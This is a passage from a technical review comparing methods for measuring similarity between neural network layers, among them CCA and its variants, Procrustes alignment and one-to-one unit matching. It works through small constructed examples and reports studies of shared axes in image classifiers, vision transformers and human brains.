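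The weights are also hard to interpret. If two units in a layer are nearly copies, CCA can put a large positive weight on one and a large negative weight on the other to pick out the small difference between them. Some researchers therefore report loadings, the correlations between a canonical mixture and each original unit. In the example, a₁ has a loading of 0.89 on the sum and 0.45 on the difference. Even when a unit has a high loading, the mixture is still a combination of units.

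When two canonical correlations are equal, the data don't determine the corresponding directions uniquely, as Bykhovskaya and Gorin show. Suppose mixtures m₁ and m₂ in A have correlation ρ with n₁ and n₂ in B, respectively, and all other correlations among the four are zero. For any angle θ, the mixtures m₁ cos θ + m₂ sin θ and n₁ cos θ + n₂ sin θ have correlation ρ(cos²θ + sin²θ) = ρ, so every angle is an equally good answer. When all the canonical correlations differ, each pair of directions is fixed except for a shared sign, but if some are nearly equal, a small change in the inputs can rotate their directions a long way.

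If two networks have the same units in a different order, every canonical correlation is 1. Any set of uncorrelated mixtures of the units can then serve as the canonical directions, so a given direction need not resemble any unit. The composed map from B to A, which applies B's projection and then the inverse of A's, avoids this problem because rotating equally correlated directions rotates them in both networks, and the two rotations cancel. If neither layer has redundant units, the map between these two networks is exactly the permutation that reorders B's units. In general, the map is arbitrary only in directions where the canonical correlation is zero, and it is unreliable where the correlation is close to zero.

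### High correlations from noise

CCA needs many more inputs than units because it otherwise finds high correlations by chance. If 100 units respond at random to 1,000 inputs, a linear regression on those units will fit about 100/1,000 = 10% of the variance of an unrelated variable, which is a correlation of √0.1 ≈ 0.32. CCA also adjusts the combination of units in the other network, which nearly doubles the chance correlation.

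Random-matrix theory gives the exact limit. Let c₁ and c₂ be the number of units in each layer divided by the number of inputs. For unrelated layers with Gaussian activations, Bykhovskaya and Gorin state that the largest squared canonical correlation approaches a fixed value as the layers and the number of inputs grow together. Its square root is

√(c₁(1 − c₂)) + √(c₂(1 − c₁))

With 100 units on each side and 1,000 inputs, both ratios are 0.1 and the formula gives 2√(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6. The finite-size correction lowers this only to about 0.59. Correlations among units within each layer make no difference, because whitening removes them. The table lists the limits from the same theory for two unrelated layers of 100 units.

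| Inputs | Inputs per unit, counting both layers | Largest canonical correlation | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

With 1,000 inputs, the best of 100 unrelated partners for a single unit has a correlation of only about 0.1. This chance level grows with the logarithm of the layer's width, while CCA's grows with the width itself, so CCA needs far more data. Like the formula for single units, the theory for CCA assumes independent inputs, so real layers can do worse than the table suggests.

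Noise can also hide a real correlation. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) describes a sharp threshold for a single true correlation between two layers. The largest measured correlation exceeds what noise alone would produce only when the true correlation is above this threshold. With 100 units per layer and 1,000 inputs, the threshold is 1/3. A true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.65, which is too high but detectable. A true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as about 0.6, the same as if there were no correlation.

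Having too few samples makes the directions unreliable, as well as the correlations. Neuroscientists use CCA to relate brain scans to measures of behaviour, with people in place of inputs. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated such data and found that a typical study has about five people per measured feature, counting both sets of features, which is the ratio in the middle row of the table. With too few people, the weights found in one sample had almost nothing in common with those found in another. In real data, about 1,000 people were too few for stable weights, while 20,000 were enough. The review *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* lists recommended minimums of 10, 42 and 50 people per feature, and reports that most of the studies it covers had fewer than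 10.

### Layers wider than the number of inputs

The table's first row shows a correlation of 1 between unrelated layers. This happens whenever the two layers together have at least as many units as there are inputs, because their spans must then share a direction. The two-unit example meets this condition. Once its mean is subtracted, a column of four numbers can vary in only three independent ways, so each layer's span is a plane in three-dimensional space, and two such planes always share a line. The first canonical correlation would therefore be 1 for almost any pair of two-unit layers, and only the second, 0.6, depends on the activations.

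Kornblith and colleagues object to similarity scores that ignore all invertible linear maps, citing a theorem about layers at least as wide as the number of inputs. Let X and Y be two activation matrices with M rows (one per input), N columns (one per unit) and rank M, which requires N ≥ M. Let s be any similarity score that doesn't change when an invertible linear map acts on its first argument. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every matrix Z.

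The proof constructs an invertible map T that turns X into Y. Adding N − M rows to X, chosen to span the directions that X's rows do not span, gives a square, invertible matrix X′. Extending Y in the same way gives Y′. Then T = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and X′T = Y′. The first M rows of this equation give XT = Y. Since s is invariant to invertible maps, s(X, Z) = s(XT, Z) = s(Y, Z).

The theorem limits every score that is invariant to invertible linear maps, so a better CCA algorithm wouldn't help. The only ways to avoid the limit are to use more inputs or to give up some of the invariance.

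### More inputs and held-out data

Running a network on more inputs is usually much cheaper than scanning more people. For two layers of equal width, keeping the largest chance correlation below 0.1 takes about 400 inputs per unit in one layer, or about 1.6 million independent tokens for layers of 4,096 units.

Measuring the correlations on held-out inputs removes chance agreement, as it does for one-to-one matching, but the result is too low when the directions were estimated from few inputs, because those directions miss the best ones. Helmer and colleagues found that cross-validation underestimates the true correlation by about as much as the estimate from the training data overestimates it. *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* shows that in the UK Biobank, a large health study, the training correlation fell and the held-out correlation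 rose towards it as the sample grew, with the held-out correlation reaching 0.33 in the full cohort. A large gap between the two correlations is therefore a sign of too few inputs.

### Ridge regularisation

Ridge regularisation adds a positive constant κ to every diagonal entry of F and G before whitening. This stops whitening from magnifying directions with very little variance and makes the calculation possible even when F has no inverse. With κ = 2, the two values in the example become 10/√(10 × 14.5) = 0.83 and 3/√(4 × 14.5) = 0.39. The value for the sum falls by 17%, and the value for the difference, which has less variance in A, falls by 34%.

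These values are no longer correlations, and they shrink towards zero as κ grows, so a similarity score has to rescale them. Williams and colleagues use a related parameter that blends the whitened activations with the originals, giving CCA at one extreme and Procrustes alignment at the other. Kornblith and colleagues see little use for ridge regularisation in measuring similarity, because the score then depends on κ, but they accept that a well-chosen κ makes a map between networks more accurate on new inputs. Horoi and colleagues, who need such a map, use regularised CCA.

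### SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues introduced singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which first reduces the dimension of each layer. It finds each layer's principal components, the uncorrelated directions in order of decreasing variance, and keeps just enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on these components and averages the canonical correlations. In their example with layers P, Q and T, the first step would discard Q's 150 noise dimensions if the noise has low variance, and would keep T's useful dimensions.

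Keeping fewer dimensions per layer reduces chance correlations. If two layers of 100 units keep 20 components each, the largest chance correlation over 1,000 inputs falls from 0.6 to 2√(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.28. However, the hard cutoff completely removes directions just below it, even if the next layer relies on them. SVCCA is also invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the retained directions the same. Stretching a low-variance direction can carry it over the cutoff and change the score.

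### Projection-weighted CCA

Morcos and colleagues keep all the canonical directions but replace the plain average with a weighted one. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They concluded that those directions were mostly noise. Their weight for direction i is

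wᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

where hᵢ is the column of the canonical mixture, zⱼ is the column of unit j in one of the layers, and ⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩ is the sum of the products of their entries. A direction that accounts for more of the layer's activity gets a larger weight. In the two-unit example, A's units give the sum twice the weight of the difference, so the score is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.6)/3 = 0.87. B's units give the two directions equal weight, and the score is 0.8. The result depends on which network supplies the weights.

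In a test on artificial data with 200 units and 2,000 inputs, Morcos and colleagues gave two layers some shared dimensions and filled the rest with weaker, unrelated noise. As the number of shared dimensions fell, the plain average of the canonical correlations dropped steeply, while the projection-weighted average stayed nearly constant. SVCCA's result was between the two. Kornblith and colleagues show that a version of the weighted average with squared terms is exactly the share of variance that linear regression explains when one layer predicts the other. Projection weighting changes only the summary score, so the canonical directions still mix units in the same way and are just as sensitive to small samples.

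### A test on real layers

Kornblith and colleagues tested these scores on ten convolutional networks with the same architecture but different initialisations. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one at the same depth. There were nine layers to choose from, so guessing would succeed 11% of the time.

| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
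| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

CKA (centred kernel alignment) is their own score. It ignores rotations but gives more weight to directions with more variance.

Sample size probably explains part of CCA's failure. Williams and colleagues note that this kind of comparison treats each channel at each image position in a convolutional layer as a separate unit. The first layers have 16 channels on images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 16,384 units, and the training set has 50,000 images. At that ratio of units to images, unrelated layers would reach a top canonical correlation of 0.94, and wide layers would look similar to each other whatever they had learned.

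CCA did much better in the same test on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens and compared layers that all had the same width. The average canonical correlation identified the correct layer 85% to 95% of the time, depending on where in the layer they recorded the activations. Linear CKA ranged from 74% to 96%. CCA's poor results on convolutional networks therefore don't justify rejecting it when inputs are plentiful and layers have equal widths.

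### Sparse weights

Sparse CCA tries to make canonical directions easier to connect to single units, which none of these remedies does. It limits the sum of the absolute weights in each mixture, which sets many of them to exactly zero. This lowers the correlation somewhat, and the algorithm has to search step by step because a single decomposition no longer gives the answer. The user must also choose how strict the limit is. If two units are nearly copies, sparse CCA may keep one and drop the other somewhat arbitrarily.

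In the strictest case, each mixture can use only one unit, and the search finds the most correlated pair of units. In the two-unit example, this lowers the top correlation from 1 to 0.82, which is the correlation between a₁ and b₁ and also between a₂ and b₂.

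## The two methods compared on small constructed cases

The true relation between layers of real networks is unknown, so it helps to try both methods first on layers where it is known. The four pairs of layers below are small enough to work through by hand. The signals s, t, n₁ and n₂ are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The inputs are unlimited, so there are no chance correlations. The matching score is the average correlation between units paired one-to-one.

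| Case | Units of A | Units of B | Matching score | Canonical correlations | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered copy | s, t | t, s | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Rotated copy | s, t | (s + t)/√2, (t − s)/√2 | 0.71 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Split feature | dog, brightness | indoor dog, outdoor dog, brightness | 0.83 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Redundant units | s, s + 0.5n₁ | s, s + 0.5n₂ | 0.90 | 1, 0 | 0.50 |

### A reordered copy

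When B has A's units in the opposite order, a₁ has a correlation of 0 with b₁ and 1 with b₂, while a₂ has a correlation of 1 with b₁ and 0 with b₂. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives a mean correlation of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The two layers also have the same linear span, so both canonical correlations are 1. The matching gives each unit's partner directly, while CCA recovers the order only through its composed map from B to A.

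### A rotated copy

Turning A's axes by 45 degrees gives b₁ = (s + t)/√2 and b₂ = (t − s)/√2. The cross-correlation matrix is

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| a₂ | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ scores 0.71, and the other pairing scores (−0.71 + 0.71)/2 = 0. The first pairing scores higher only because one correlation in the second is negative. In absolute value, the two pairings tie. A correlation of 0.71 would count as a decent match in many studies, but half of b₁'s variance comes from s and half from t, so b₁ corresponds to a₁ no more than to a₂.

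CCA finds two correlations of 1, and its composed map rebuilds A exactly, with a₁ = (b₁ − b₂)/√2 and a₂ = (b₁ + b₂)/√2. It can't match a₁ to a single unit of B because no unit of B is equal to a₁.

The gap between the scores can be much larger in wide layers. Some rotations of a 64-unit layer spread each unit evenly over all 64 new coordinates. If B is such a rotation of A, and A's units are uncorrelated, each unit of A has a correlation of 1/√64 = 0.125, in absolute value, with every unit of B. The matching score can't exceed 0.125, but all 64 canonical correlations are still 1.

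Khosla and Williams randomly rotated the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. Many of the original filters visibly detect edges, but the rotated filters show few signs of edge detection. Rotating the filters also rotates the layer's activations before the nonlinearity, so CCA can't distinguish the two sets, while soft matching can.

### A split feature

Suppose A has a unit that responds to dogs, while B has one unit for dogs indoors and another for dogs outdoors. Both networks also have a brightness unit, which is uncorrelated with the dog units. Out of every ten photographs, one shows a dog indoors, one shows a dog outdoors and eight show no dog. Each dog unit outputs 1 for the photographs it responds to and 0 for the rest.

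A's dog unit has an average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.16. The indoor unit has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09. The two units are on together for one photograph in ten, so their covariance is 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08, and their correlation is 0.08/√(0.16 × 0.09) = 2/3. The outdoor unit has the same correlation with A's dog unit.

Rectangular matching pairs the brightness units, at a correlation of 1, and pairs A's dog unit with one of the two halves, at 2/3. The average is 0.83. The choice between the halves is arbitrary, and the other half is left unmatched. Semi-matching from B's side is more informative, because it matches both the indoor and outdoor units to the same unit in A.

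CCA recovers the whole feature, because the sum of B's indoor and outdoor units equals A's dog unit. Its score is perfect even though B's units distinguish indoor dogs from outdoor dogs and A's don't, because CCA finds only two pairs of directions, one for each unit in the narrower layer. Linear regression from A to B reveals the difference, since A's units explain only 4/9 of the variance of B's indoor unit.

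### Redundant units

In the last pair, each network has one clean copy of s and one noisy copy, and the noise differs between the networks. The noisy units have variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which gives these correlations:

| | b₁ = s | b₂ = s + 0.5n₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ = s | 1 | 1/√1.25 = 0.894 |
| a₂ = s + 0.5n₁ | 0.894 | 1/1.25 = 0.8 |

Pairing clean with clean and noisy with noisy gives an average correlation of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. Pairing each clean unit with the other network's noisy unit gives 0.894. The correct pairing scores only 0.006 higher, so with a modest number of inputs the wrong pairing could easily score higher instead.

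A's units span the directions s and n₁, and B's span s and n₂. CCA finds s first, with a correlation of 1. The next direction in each network has to be uncorrelated with s, which leaves n₁ and n₂. Their correlation is 0, so the average of the two correlations is 0.5.

Adding more noisy copies widens the gap. Let A have 100 units of the form s + 0.5n, each with its own noise, and let B have 100 more with separate noise. Every pair of one unit from A and one from B has a correlation of 0.8, so the matching score is also 0.8. The top canonical correlation, between the sums of the units, is 10,000/10,025 = 0.998. The other 99 are 0, so the average of all 100 is about 0.01.

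### When CCA's score has to be higher

CCA has more freedom than one-to-one matching because it compares mixtures of units. A mixture can put all its weight on one unit, so CCA's candidates include every pair of units. On the same data, the top canonical correlation is therefore never below the correlation of the best matched pair or the matching score.

The average canonical correlation has no such guarantee, because CCA counts a direction once, no matter how many units carry it. With the redundant units, matching counts s twice, while CCA counts it once and its second canonical correlation comes from noise.

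CCA's average correlation is guaranteed to be at least as high as that of one-to-one matching when the layers have equal width and the units within each layer are uncorrelated with one another. Whitening then only rescales the units, and CCA reduces to Procrustes alignment, as *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) notes. Procrustes alignment optimizes over a set of maps that includes every permutation, so one-to-one matching can't do better. The rotated copy meets these conditions. The guarantee doesn't cover the redundant units, because the two units in each layer have a correlation of 0.894.

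Scores that account for variance are much closer to the matching score, because the noise makes up only 10% of A's variance when both units have variance one. With the formulas in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the redundant units score 0.81 on projection-weighted CCA and 0.90 on both linear regression and linear CKA. Whether 0.5 or 0.9 is the better summary depends on the question. The lower score is a justified warning if the next layer relies on n₁.

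### Procrustes alignment

Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings YQ as close as possible to X. Like CCA, it loses the identity of single units, but it can't stretch a weak direction to count as much as a strong one, as CCA can.

The derivation in Williams and colleagues, who credit the result to Schönemann, starts from the squared distance. Let X and Y hold standardised columns, so that C = XᵀY is the cross-correlation matrix. Then

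‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(CQ)

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Q preserves lengths, so only the last term depends on it, and the task is to make tr(CQ) as large as possible. If Q had to be a permutation, this would be the assignment problem. For rotations and reflections, a singular value decomposition gives the answer:

1. Write C = UΛVᵀ, where Λ has the singular values λ₁, λ₂, … on its diagonal, none of them negative.
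2. Moving U to the end of the product doesn't change the trace, so tr(CQ) = tr(ΛZ), where Z = VᵀQU.
3. This trace is λ₁z₁₁ + λ₂z₂₂ + …. Z is itself a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries exceeds 1.
4. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix. This requires Q = VUᵀ, and the maximum is λ₁ + λ₂ + ….

Dividing the maximum by the number of units gives a score on the same scale as the matching score. For the rotated copy, C is a rotation, so both singular values are 1 and the score is 1. Q turns B's axes back by 45 degrees. For the redundant units, the singular values are 1.8 and 0, so the score is 0.9. Matching also gave 0.9, so allowing rotations does not raise the score in this case.

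Procrustes alignment can also be more useful than CCA in practice. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* cites work by Smith and colleagues in which Procrustes alignment outperformed CCA at aligning word embeddings from different languages.

### One objective for three kinds of map

Permutations, rotations and unrestricted linear maps are easiest to compare when all three minimise the same error. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) frames the problem as finding the map, within a chosen class, that leaves the smallest squared distance between the layers. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) uses one such objective for permutations, Procrustes alignment and linear regression.

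The next table gives the share of A's variance that each kind of map explains, which is 1 − ‖X − YT‖²/‖X‖² for the best allowed map T. The columns are standardised.

| Case | Permutation | Procrustes | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated copy | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant units | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated layers | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The entries in each row cannot decrease from left to right, because each kind of map includes the previous one as a special case. CCA does not fit into this ordering because whitening changes the objective, so its average of 0.5 for the redundant units can be lower than all three entries in their row.

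In the last two rows, regression has an advantage because it can shrink B's activations, which is separate from rotating or mixing them. Permutations and rotations preserve the size of B's activations, so when the layers are unrelated, their error is twice the variance of A, whereas regression can shrink its prediction to zero. For the redundant units, regression predicts both of A's units from b₁ and leaves out the noisy b₂, which no invertible map could do. Reporting the correlation between YT and X instead of the error removes the effect of overall size, but not the effect of shrinking some coordinates more than others.

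### Reading the gap between scores

The scores have to rise on the data used for fitting, so the rise alone is not evidence about the networks. With finite data, even unrelated layers produce a gap. For example, two unrelated layers might have 100 units each, with no correlation between units in the same layer, and be compared on 1,000 inputs. Matching then reaches an average correlation of about 0.07 by chance, and Procrustes alignment reaches about 0.27, according to random-matrix theory. This gap of 0.20 comes from sampling noise and does not show that the layers share a geometry in rotated axes.

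The remedy is to fit each map on some inputs and score it on others. The order is then no longer guaranteed, because a freer map can fit noise and do worse than a permutation on new inputs. Williams and colleagues argue that freer maps need more inputs to avoid overfitting, and in their tests on convolutional networks, the scores for these maps took more inputs to settle. If Procrustes alignment still beats the permutation on new inputs, the layers share structure that doesn't line up with single units. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla found the same order in image classifiers using five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the inputs in turn for scoring and fits on the rest.

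Matching and CCA also have different chance levels, so their raw scores aren't directly comparable. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* therefore rescales each score against its own threshold from shuffled inputs. After rescaling, a matching score of 0.3 could be higher than a CCA score of 0.4.

Held-out testing removes overfitting, but a full linear map can still overestimate the correlation between two sets of representations. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a simulation with 64 whitened dimensions and a known shared correlation. The maps were fitted on 50,000 points and tested on a separate 10,000. When the true correlation was 0.3, Procrustes alignment measured 0.295 and a full linear map measured 0.399. Across all settings, Procrustes alignment underestimated the correlation by 0.004 on average,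 while the linear map overestimated it by 0.063.

With so many points per dimension, overfitting can't explain much of that excess. A likelier cause is that a linear map can shrink the coordinates it predicts badly. Suppose two layers have canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.1. On whitened activations, Procrustes alignment gives a score of 0.5, their average. Regression multiplies the first coordinate by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, so the well-predicted coordinate contributes more to the score. The correlation over both coordinates becomes √((0.81 + 0.01)/2) = 0.64, and testing on more new inputs doesn't remove the increase. In the simulation, scaling each dimension separately also gave scores that were too high, while using one scale factor for all dimensions didn't change them, which fits this explanation.

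More powerful maps can be even more misleading. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) simulates recordings from several subjects whose true agreement is known, then trains a small neural network on the pooled data using only class labels. The agreement measured on held-out trials can exceed the true agreement. One measured value, 0.837, would have wrongly suggested a successful alignment.

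### What each pattern of scores suggests

If the matching score and the average canonical correlation are both high on held-out inputs, the simplest explanation is that the networks have largely the same units in a different order. But a particular unit may still have no good match. A layer with 90 perfect pairs and 10 uncorrelated ones has a matching score of 0.9, and the unit that a researcher has labelled may be in one of the uncorrelated pairs. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar point about comparisons between models and brains, where averages over stimuli or brain areas can hide real differences. Researchers can find poorly matched units by checking individual pairs on more than one kind of input.

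A high CCA score with a low matching score suggests either that the two networks share information but represent it along different axes, as in the rotated copy, or that one network splits features across several units and the other doesn't. Semi-matching can reveal a split because several units in one network choose the same partner in the other.

When two layers differ by a rotation, independent component analysis (ICA) may find a correspondence between them even though their units don't match. ICA whitens a layer and then looks for the rotation that makes its coordinates as independent as possible. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, separate training runs give nearly the same intermediate layers up to a rotation or reflection. It also proves that ICA can reduce this remaining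 difference to reordering and sign flips.

ICA works on the rotated copy if, for example, s and t each take only the values 1 and −1. Exactly one of b₁ and b₂ is then 0 on any input, so the two are dependent even though they are uncorrelated, and ICA can use that dependence to recover s and t. Matching the recovered components by absolute correlation would give a score of 1. If s and t were Gaussian, every rotation of them would have the same distribution, and ICA could not recover them.

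A large gap between the one-to-one matching score and the CCA score doesn't prove that a network's axes are arbitrary. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two networks are linearly equivalent at two adjacent layers, and the task is hard enough, their units must match one to one up to rescaling. A high CCA score at a single layer doesn't meet that condition.

The opposite pattern, with only the matching score high, suggests redundancy: many units carry the same few strong signals, and the networks differ in their weaker directions. Those weak directions may be noise, or they may be what distinguishes one network's computation from the other's. Removing them and measuring the effect on the output would help to tell which. Another useful check is how much the matching score drops under a different pairing. With the redundant units it drops by only 0.006, so the high score is weak evidence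 about which unit corresponds to which.

Two networks can represent exactly the same things and still score low on both methods, so low scores only suggest that the networks represent different things. One reason is that both methods detect only linear relationships. If A's only unit is s, B's only unit is s², and s is symmetric around zero, the correlation is 0 even though A's unit determines B's.

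Another reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, model two networks that hold identical features but compress them into their units with unrelated random weights. When features far outnumber units, linear CKA is roughly the number of units divided by the number of features, or about 0.1 for 1,000 features in 100 units. The average squared canonical correlation is also about 0.1, because the layers span two random 100-dimensional subspaces of the same 1,000-dimensional space. The compression need not lose information, since the features can be recovered from the activations if few enough of them are active at once.

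Linear CKA can even give a lower score to the pair of networks with more features in common. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that two networks with all their features in common could score lower than two with only some in common, if the first pair compressed its features more heavily.

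## How far trained networks share individual units

In 2015, Li and colleagues counted how many units one trained image classifier shares with another. Their four networks followed AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and three fully connected layers. They computed correlations between units over the whole ImageNet validation set, which has too many samples for chance to produce high correlations. For one pair of networks, they counted the units in the first that had no partner in the second with a correlation above 0.5.

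| Layer | Units | Share with no partner above 0.5 | Units with a partner (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 80 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 161 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 142 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 31 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 64 |

In conv1, correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best-matched units to about 0.3 for the worst. Semi-matching and one-to-one matching gave most of the well-matched units the same partner. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only in some runs.

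A unit with no good one-to-one match might still correspond to a small group of units. To test this, Li and colleagues trained linear maps that predict each unit of one network from the units of the other, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, as in sparse CCA. The map used an average of 4.7 units to predict each target unit in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2.

Li and colleagues interpreted these results as a code somewhere between local and distributed. Single units in a local code matter enough that every network relearns them, whereas the units in a fully distributed code are only one possible set of axes for a larger space, so predicting one unit takes many units of the other network. The first two layers looked like a mixture of a local code and a slightly distributed one, in which small groups of units span the same subspace. In one conv1 example, four units in each network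 spanned the same four-dimensional subspace.

In conv1, the sparse map had a prediction error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 for the map with no penalty. In conv2, the errors were 0.392 and 0.372. With the strongest penalty, which should leave almost no weights to predict with, the error was about 0.5 in every layer. Relative to that baseline, the sparse map removed about half of the error in conv1 but only about a fifth in conv2. In conv2, a few units predicted nearly as well as all of them, but neither map was accurate. From conv3 to conv5, the maps predicted poorly even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues did not know why.

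### A larger comparison in 2025

In a much larger study of newer networks, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 classifiers on ImageNet, with different random initialisations within each pair. For each channel, they used only the response at the centre of the image, but a randomly chosen position gave nearly the same results. They aligned corresponding layers with a permutation, a Procrustes map and linear regression, and scored each map by correlation on held-out images.

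Regression did only slightly better than Procrustes alignment, and permutations scored clearly lower. All three scores declined with depth. The average Procrustes score for trained networks was about 2.5 times as high as for untrained networks in the first half of the network, and about six times as high in the second half.

The good linear fit in deep layers suggests that Li and colleagues' maps may have failed there because of how the maps were trained, rather than because the networks had little in common. This is only a guess, because the architectures differ. The small gap between Procrustes and regression more clearly indicates that two runs of the same design differ mostly by a rotation or reflection of their activations, with little stretching. The permutation scores measure how much of this difference is a reordering of units.

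### Rotating one network

To find out whether the networks share axes, Kapoor and colleagues used the same kind of rotation test as Khosla and Williams. They randomly rotated one network's activations at a given layer, then searched again for the best permutation. If the units were arbitrary axes, the permutation score would stay about the same.

It nearly always fell. The table gives the lowest and highest scores over the convolutional layers of the ImageNet networks.

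| Network | Original units | After rotation | Stated change | Same change as a fall from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202–0.721 | 0.154–0.581 | 10–202% | 9–67% |
| ResNet50 | 0.225–0.791 | 0.143–0.739 | 3–181% | 3–64% |
| VGG16 | 0.288–0.746 | 0.181–0.599 | 22–81% | 18–45% |
| VGG19 | 0.292–0.799 | 0.171–0.562 | 42–90% | 30–47% |

Kapoor and colleagues describe the changes as drops, but a positive score can't drop by 202% and stay positive, so the percentages must be gains relative to the rotated score. A gain of 202% means the original score was about three times the rotated one, so the score fell by 67% after rotation. The last column converts all the figures this way. The ranges aren't paired by layer, so the layer with the lowest original score may not have the lowest rotated score.

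The effect was smaller in networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The largest gain there was 64%, and rotation raised the score by about 3% in at least one ResNet50 layer. In a ResNet50 trained without labels, with momentum contrast, rotation lowered the average score by about 15%, so shared axes don't require training on labels.

Khosla and Williams had earlier rotated the axes gradually, using fractional powers Q^α of a random rotation Q, where α = 0 leaves the units unchanged and α = 1 applies the full rotation. They recomputed the soft-matching score at each step. For two ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different initialisations, the score fell steadily as α grew, in both early and late layers. The same happened when they compared a ResNet20 with a VGG16, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100.

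Vision transformers were an exception. Kapoor and colleagues trained several copies of ViT-B/16, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as tokens, and recorded the activations of a special token that collects information from all the patches. Procrustes alignment and regression again scored about equally well, but rotating the axes made no detectable difference to the permutation score in any layer.

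### What a fall under rotation proves

A fall in the matching score shows that the original axes are special as a set, but not that each unit has its own counterpart. Suppose every unit in two wide layers responds to overall brightness plus independent noise of equal variance. Every unit of A then has a correlation of 0.5 with every unit of B, so no unit has a true partner.

Rotating A produces coordinates that contain different amounts of brightness, about half of them with a negative sign. The average signed correlation drops to about 0, and the average absolute correlation drops to about 0.37. The original axes are unusual in this example because they all correlate positively with brightness, but a researcher who had labelled unit 17 of A would still find no counterpart for it in B.

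Under semi-matching, rotation instead raises the score, from 0.5 to about 0.67 with 512 units, because each unit of B can take whichever rotated coordinate contains the most brightness. The outcome of a rotation test therefore depends on the matching rule, especially when all the units share a strong signal. The earlier check, scoring a different pairing of the same units, would reveal the problem here because every pairing gets the same score.

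### Shared axes in brains

Similar tests exist for the brain, mostly with functional MRI, which measures activity in voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. These studies treat voxels as units, so they can't show whether single neurons match.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for privileged axes in recordings from several brain systems and in convolutional networks trained on natural images and sounds. They found axes that were consistent across individual brains, across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. Networks can therefore learn some of the brain's axes without being given information about which categories matter to people.

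Kapoor and colleagues compared four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Soft matching of their voxels scored nearly as high as Procrustes alignment, so rotating the axes added little. In artificial networks, permutations had fallen well short of Procrustes. The gap between Procrustes and regression was small in the networks but substantial between the brains. The researchers suggest that the brains' anatomy and organisation vary in ways that a rotation can't correct, or that the boundaries of the brain areas don't line up exactly between people.

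Khosla and Williams used the same photographs to compare brains with four image classifiers. Researchers associate the ventral stream, one of several streams in the human visual system, with recognising objects. With linear regression, all four classifiers predicted all three high-level streams in much the same order. With soft matching, however, the classifiers fitted the ventral stream better than the other two, and convolutional networks fitted it better than transformers did. Regression apparently hid these differences because it can combine many units to predict a voxel's response.

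*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) is less favourable to the idea of shared axes. It reports that two people's brains share many dimensions of activity, but most appear only after a separate rotation for each person. Only about the ten strongest dimensions had a common location in the cortex. However, the study's stricter comparison aligned the brains by anatomy. If two people had voxels with the same responses in slightly different places, this comparison could miss the match, while matching by correlation would pair them. The paper notes that better anatomical alignment might uncover more shared dimensions.

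### Hidden units of language models

Researchers have matched two kinds of unit across training runs of transformer language models. The first is a hidden unit in an MLP, the small fully connected network in each layer. Each hidden unit passes through a nonlinear activation function. The second is a single number in the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

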